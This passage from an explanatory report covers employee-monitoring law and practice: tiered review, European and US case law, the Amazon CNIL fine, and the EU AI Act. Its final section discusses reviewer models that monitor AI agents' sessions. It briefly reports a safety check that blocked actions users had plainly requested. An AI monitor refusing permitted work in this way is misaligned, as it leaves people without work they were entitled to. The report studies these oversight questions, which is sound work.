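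The findings on rule-breaking are more awkward for security teams, whose job is to prevent it. For *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022), Thiel, Bonner and colleagues surveyed more than 100 US employees. Monitored employees were more likely to report taking unapproved breaks, stealing equipment and deliberately working slowly. Because employers may monitor more where people already misbehave, the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave another 200 employees tasks with an opportunity to cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more. The researchers argue that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct, and that fair treatment reduces the effect.

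Cheating on a researcher's task has few consequences, so the experiment is weak evidence about serious theft. The Danish tax audits described earlier had the opposite result: people reported more of their income after an audit or the threat of one. Perhaps a credible check on a particular act deters people, while a general feeling of being watched makes them leave judgments of right and wrong to whoever is watching. If so, a firm would do better to announce that it audits payroll changes than that it watches everything.

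Newer work examines harms that performance figures would not show. Jansen, Noorda and colleagues (2026), in *Watched but Not Seen*, treat electronic monitoring as a form of imprisonment at work and study its effect on social recognition (broadly, whether people feel valued by others). Siegel's doctoral dissertation examines whether the purpose employees see in a monitoring system changes its effect on their attitudes and stress. This is directly relevant to security monitoring because a firm can state a different purpose, and keep to it, without changing its software.

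### Whether tiers protect privacy

A firm that read everyone's messages would expose the private affairs of 2,000 people to find two offenders. In a tiered system, software compares everyone's activity records, and a person opens content only when there is a reason to. If the example firm's monitor flags 22 employees in a month, reviewers read nothing about the other 1,978. Having no monitoring also puts privacy at risk, because a dishonest colleague could steal employees' salary and health records.

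This argument assumes that the intrusion happens when somebody reads a record, not when the firm collects it. But activity records can reveal private facts even if they include no content. Repeated visits to a cancer clinic's booking page suggest an illness, and regular calls to a union office suggest membership. Once the records exist, a manager may want them for another purpose, a court may order the firm to hand them over, or an intruder may steal them. Employees who know about the records may also avoid looking up advice on, say, harassment by a manager.

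Tiers protect people less if any anomaly is enough to open their files. With a monthly false positive rate of 1%, about one innocent employee in nine would have their files opened over a year. An anomaly is also weak grounds for suspicion, since only about 8% of the people the example firm's monitor flags are guilty.

Both objections apply to Paul Renner, an invented payroll clerk at the example firm. His mother has a stroke, and he begins logging in at 5 a.m. and after 10 p.m., often from the hospital's network. The unusual hours, with the likelihood ratio of 4 used earlier, raise his probability of misconduct from the firm's base rate of 0.1% to 0.4%. If an unfamiliar network has a ratio of 3, the probability reaches 1.2%, just above the 1% at which reviewing a payroll clerk's logs was worth the cost. But his mother's illness explains both signals. If the team counts them as one signal,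 the probability stays at 0.4% and nobody reviews his case.

If the team does count them twice, the reviewer should begin with Renner's payroll changes, because that is where a dishonest clerk would do harm. The reviewer can close the case without learning why Renner works at night if each change matches an approved request. If the hours still matter, human resources can confirm, without giving the reason, that he has an approved schedule change. Neither step involves reading his messages to his family.

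The tiers protect Renner if the reviewer checks the payroll before investigating him. They do not fully answer the objection to collecting the data, because the firm still holds a record that places him in a hospital night after night. The firm could have its software record only that the network was new and soon delete the address, but an investigator into a real theft would then have less evidence.

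Cases like Renner's may be common among the false alarms. Suppose illness or caring duties give 100 of the firm's 2,000 employees irregular hours, and the monitor wrongly flags 10% of them in a month but only 0.5% of everyone else. It flags 10 people in the small group and about 10 in the rest of the firm. The overall false positive rate is still about 1%, but 5% of the staff receive about half of the false alarms.

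This could also be unlawful in the European Union. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Italian station worker who had asked for fixed shifts to care for her severely disabled son. It held that the ban on indirect discrimination at work, which covers neutral rules that put a protected group at a disadvantage, extends to parents in her position. It is less certain whether a court would apply the same reasoning to a man caring for his mother, or to an alarm rather than a shift rota.

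### Bărbulescu v. Romania

The leading European judgment on reading employees' messages concerns a Romanian sales engineer, Bogdan Bărbulescu. His employer asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' enquiries. The company's rules banned personal use of its equipment. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for just over a week, then confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included intimate exchanges with his fiancée. It then dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld its decision.

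In 2016 a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had not violated the rights of an employee whose employer monitored his messages. The Grand Chamber reversed that decision in 2017, holding by eleven votes to six that Romania had violated his right to respect for private life and correspondence, according to the Court's *Monitoring of an employee’s electronic communications amounted to a breach* (2017). The Romanian courts had not established whether the employer told him beforehand that it might read the content of his messages, and had not properly examined whether the monitoring was necessary.

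The judgment set out what national courts should consider in such cases:

- whether the employer gave clear notice before the monitoring began
- how far the monitoring went, including whether it covered the flow of messages or their content, how long it lasted and how many people saw the results
- whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier for content
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
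- what the consequences were for the employee, and whether the employer used the results for its stated purpose
- whether the employee had adequate safeguards, especially against the reading of content without prior notice

The distinction between flow and content is almost the same as the one between activity records and content records, so a tiered system has a legal advantage over one that reads everything. The court treated flow as less sensitive than content, but an employer still has to justify collecting it.

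Chatzinikolaou (2017), a legal scholar at Ghent University, cautioned that the judgment's value to employees depends on its grounds, which were fairly narrow. The court faulted Romania for an inadequate review and did not forbid employers from reading messages.

A later judgment, *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), deals more directly with weak suspicion. A supermarket manager had noticed large unexplained losses and installed hidden cameras over the tills for ten days. The Grand Chamber found no violation, even though staff had not been told about those cameras. It relied on the reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct and the scale of the losses, and added that the slightest suspicion would not be enough. The manager had evidence of theft, but Renner's alarm would show only that he had changed his hours, so it would be a poor basis for secretly reading his messages.

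### The Amazon warehouse penalty

Amazon's French warehouse company gives workers hand-held scanners that record each item they handle. In December 2023 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined the company €32 million. The CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes three indicators that the regulator considered illegal. The first signalled an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. The other two recorded when a scanner had been idle for ten minutes or more, and interruptions of between one and ten minutes. The CNIL considered that workers might have to justify even a very short pause.

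The CNIL also objected to Amazon keeping all the data and the resulting statistics on every worker for 31 days, because supervisors could use real-time data to help a struggling worker and weekly totals would be enough for appraisals. In setting the fine, it gave weight to the monitoring being exhaustive and permanent, which supports the view that collecting data can itself be an intrusion.

Two years later the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports that the court accepted all three indicators. The speed indicator appeared only after an abnormally fast scan and did not require anyone to work at a particular pace. The idle-time indicator appeared only after more than ten minutes, and the court found that the third indicator covered only the time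 just before and after scheduled breaks. But the court held that keeping every indicator for 31 days was unlawful, because Amazon had not shown why its purposes required it.

The case concerned productivity, but the court's reasoning favours signals that appear only past a threshold. This is a problem for layered monitoring, which raises few alarms but needs a continuous record to build its baselines. A firm therefore has to justify the record separately from the alarms.

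Security justifies long retention better than work scheduling does. When Google searched Linwei Ding's history at the end of December 2023, his uploads were between seven and nineteen months old, so logs kept for 31 days would have contained none of them. Logs kept for a year would have lost the uploads from 2022 but kept the later ones. The CNIL's 2021 recommendation on access logs generally supports keeping them for six months to a year. But a firm cannot justify a year of storage on security grounds and then use the same records to appraise people.

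### British guidance and American law

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. Employers must have a clear purpose and a lawful basis, choose the least intrusive means that works, and tell workers what they collect and why. If the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to workers, the employer must assess its impact before starting. The regulator allows covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, and notes that people expect more privacy when they work at home. In its survey of the public, 70% said they would find monitoring by an employer intrusive, and only 19% would feel comfortable taking a job if they knew the employer would monitor them.

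The regulator has enforced the principle of least intrusion. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees at its leisure centres, since it could have used identity cards instead. Parliament changed the rules on automated decisions in 2025, so a firm should check whether the guidance has since been revised.

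The United States has no general equivalent of these rules. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 prohibits intercepting electronic messages but makes exceptions for consent and for companies that provide the messaging system. A private firm can often read messages on its own systems once it has told staff in a written policy that it may. Labour law also restricts spying on union organising.

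The constitutional ban on unreasonable searches protects only government employees. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), a police department read an officer's pager messages to find out whether its monthly limit was too low. The Supreme Court held the search reasonable because it had a legitimate work-related purpose and was not excessively intrusive. The department had looked at only two months of messages and left out those he sent off duty.

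Some states go further. Since 2022, New York has required private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring and obtain their acknowledgement. The law requires little else, whereas in Europe employers must also show that the monitoring is necessary and proportionate. A firm with staff on both continents can apply the European standard to everyone, which is simpler and probably better for trust, or keep separate settings for each country.

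### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk. Firms may use such systems but will have to meet extra requirements. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment published in July moved the date for workplace systems to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. A model of detector lawfully on the market before then can stay on sale without the new obligations unless its design changes significantly. Detectors change often, so few suppliers could rely on that exception for long.

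Since February 2025, employers have been barred from using AI to infer employees' emotions from biometric data such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A security team therefore cannot lawfully look for resentful insiders by using AI to analyse employees' expressions on video calls.

It is less clear whether the high-risk rules cover insider-threat detection. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, make classification depend on a system's intended purpose. Their examples exclude from the workplace category a courier company's system that tracks parcels and alerts the employee in charge when one goes astray, because it monitors workers only incidentally. They include a law firm's system that scores associates on their billing hours and responsiveness and allocates cases accordingly.

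By that logic, software that looks for malicious programs on servers probably falls outside the scope, even if its alerts happen to name an account. A system that gives each employee a behavioural risk score, which the employer may use to restrict or dismiss them, looks much more like the law firm's. This is an inference from examples about other kinds of work, and the final guidelines could set a different boundary.

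Under the draft, the Commission treats several AI components as one system if together they materially influence a decision about a person, so a firm could not exempt the first tier by calling it a filter. Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification either. Some narrow or preparatory tools can qualify for an exemption, but Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* points out that a system that profiles people cannot. Profiling includes automated evaluation of someone's reliability or behaviour, so a personal risk score counts as profiling.

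When the rules apply, an employer will have to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the logs it generates. *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives six months as the minimum period for keeping those logs. The logs document how the AI system operated, so the rule does not authorise keeping every employee's raw activity for as long. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the law behind the Amazon fine, already applies to all of this monitoring.

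### Building the limits into the system

The notice to employees should list the kinds of records the firm collects, their purposes, who can see them, how long the firm keeps them and how an employee can challenge a finding. It need not include alarm thresholds. In some countries the firm also has to negotiate with employee representatives. German works councils, for instance, have a say in the introduction of technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

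A promise to use the records only for security is more credible if the system prevents managers from searching them. Otherwise, somebody will eventually use the login data to find out who starts late. Storage is also so cheap that cost won't force the firm to delete anything, so it has to set its own limits on how long it keeps records.

| Record | Who can open it | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Activity records about staff | Detection software, and investigators with an open case | 12 months |
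| Staff messages and files | Investigators, after a second person approves | Copied only for a case, and deleted after the case and any appeal |
| Agents' tool calls | The security team and the agent's owner | 12 months |
| Employees' instructions to agents | Automated reviewers, and people after a flag or in an approved audit | 90 days, or until a case ends |
| Weekly totals for large teams, without names | Managers | 3 years |

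The periods are illustrative, and a firm would have to defend each one. The 90-day limit on instructions is the most debatable, because an investigator who discovers harm in the fourth month will know what the agent did but not what its user asked for. A firm might reasonably keep instructions from sessions on live systems longer and delete the rest sooner.

The people who can open these records need monitoring too. The CNIL found that several users at Amazon shared one account for the video surveillance software and that its password was weak, which made it harder to trace what each person had viewed or done. Each investigator should have a personal account and enter a case number before opening a record, and somebody outside the security team should check the access log.

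An appeal matters most once a score affects someone's job. The GDPR generally prohibits basing decisions with serious effects on automated processing alone, and having a manager sign whatever the software recommends may not satisfy it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A court could take the same view of a risk score that managers always follow.

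The employee should be able to see the evidence, with other people's data removed, and explain the circumstances to someone who can overturn the finding. If the appeal succeeds, the team also has to correct the label, the risk score and the baseline. If the team only closed Renner's case, his hours would trigger the same alarm the next month.

A firm can check whether the monitor wrongly flags some groups more often than others by comparing the share of each group that it flags. So few employees are guilty that this share is close to the group's false positive rate. The comparison is harder for small groups. If the monitor flags 2% of a group of 100 each month and 1% of everyone else, the firm should expect two flags a month in that group instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. Over a year it should expect 24 instead of 12, which would be convincing if the flags were independent.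 They usually are not, because the monitor tends to flag the same people again, so the firm should count the people flagged as well as the flags.

Such a check may require data about health or ethnicity, which European law protects especially strictly. The July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), allows firms that use AI systems to process such data exceptionally to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including anonymised data, would not work. They must also restrict access to the data, avoid passing it to others and delete it once they have corrected the bias. For Renner's group, the firm could start with a less sensitive check, such as comparing flag rates for people with and without an approved change of hours.

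### Employees in the agents' logs

When an employee works through an agent, the agent's log also becomes a record of the employee. The example firm's agents complete 1,000 sessions a day. If its 2,000 staff start all of them, the average employee leaves about 125 transcripts in a working year of 250 days. Each shows when the person worked, what they asked for, what they misunderstood and which actions they approved. Some will contain private information, such as an employee's request to move her meetings because she has chemotherapy on Thursdays.

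The privacy argument for tiered monitoring is much weaker when staff use AI agents, because a reviewer model may read the content of every session. OpenAI's reviewer did this for nearly all of the company's internal coding agents in March. Under such a system, the reviewer reads the whole conversation when an employee asks an agent to tidy a database, whereas doing the same job by hand would leave a list of commands.

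Hiding the employee's words from the monitor would not work, since Anthropic's check for Claude Code blocked actions that users had plainly requested when it could not read their messages. The employee's name can be just as necessary. In the case of the deleted customer records, Dana Ortiz was cleared because the log recorded her instruction and linked it to her.

The firm can still limit what people see. It can replace the employee's name with a code that investigators may reverse only when a case requires it, and instruct the reviewer model to report on the agent's conduct and quote only what it needs from the conversation. Random audits need more care, because people read sessions in which nothing has gone wrong. Software can remove names and obvious personal details before a person reads the sample, although it will miss some. Employees should also learn before their first session that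 the firm records their instructions and that software reads them, because many people write to an agent as casually as they talk to a colleague.

The GDPR covers these transcripts because they are data about an identifiable person. It is less clear whether a message to an agent counts as "correspondence" under the European Convention on Human Rights, since no human receives it, but the right to private life could protect its content anyway. The questions from *Bărbulescu* are a sensible test in either case.

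Under the Commission's draft approach to the AI Act, a firm that uses a monitor only to catch agents' mistakes has a good argument that its monitoring of employees is incidental. That argument would fail if the firm began to rank employees by how often their agents were flagged, or used their token counts to measure effort. The ranking would also be a poor guide to employees' conduct, because an engineer whose agents work on live databases will collect more flags than a colleague whose agents draft presentations, even if the engineer is more careful.
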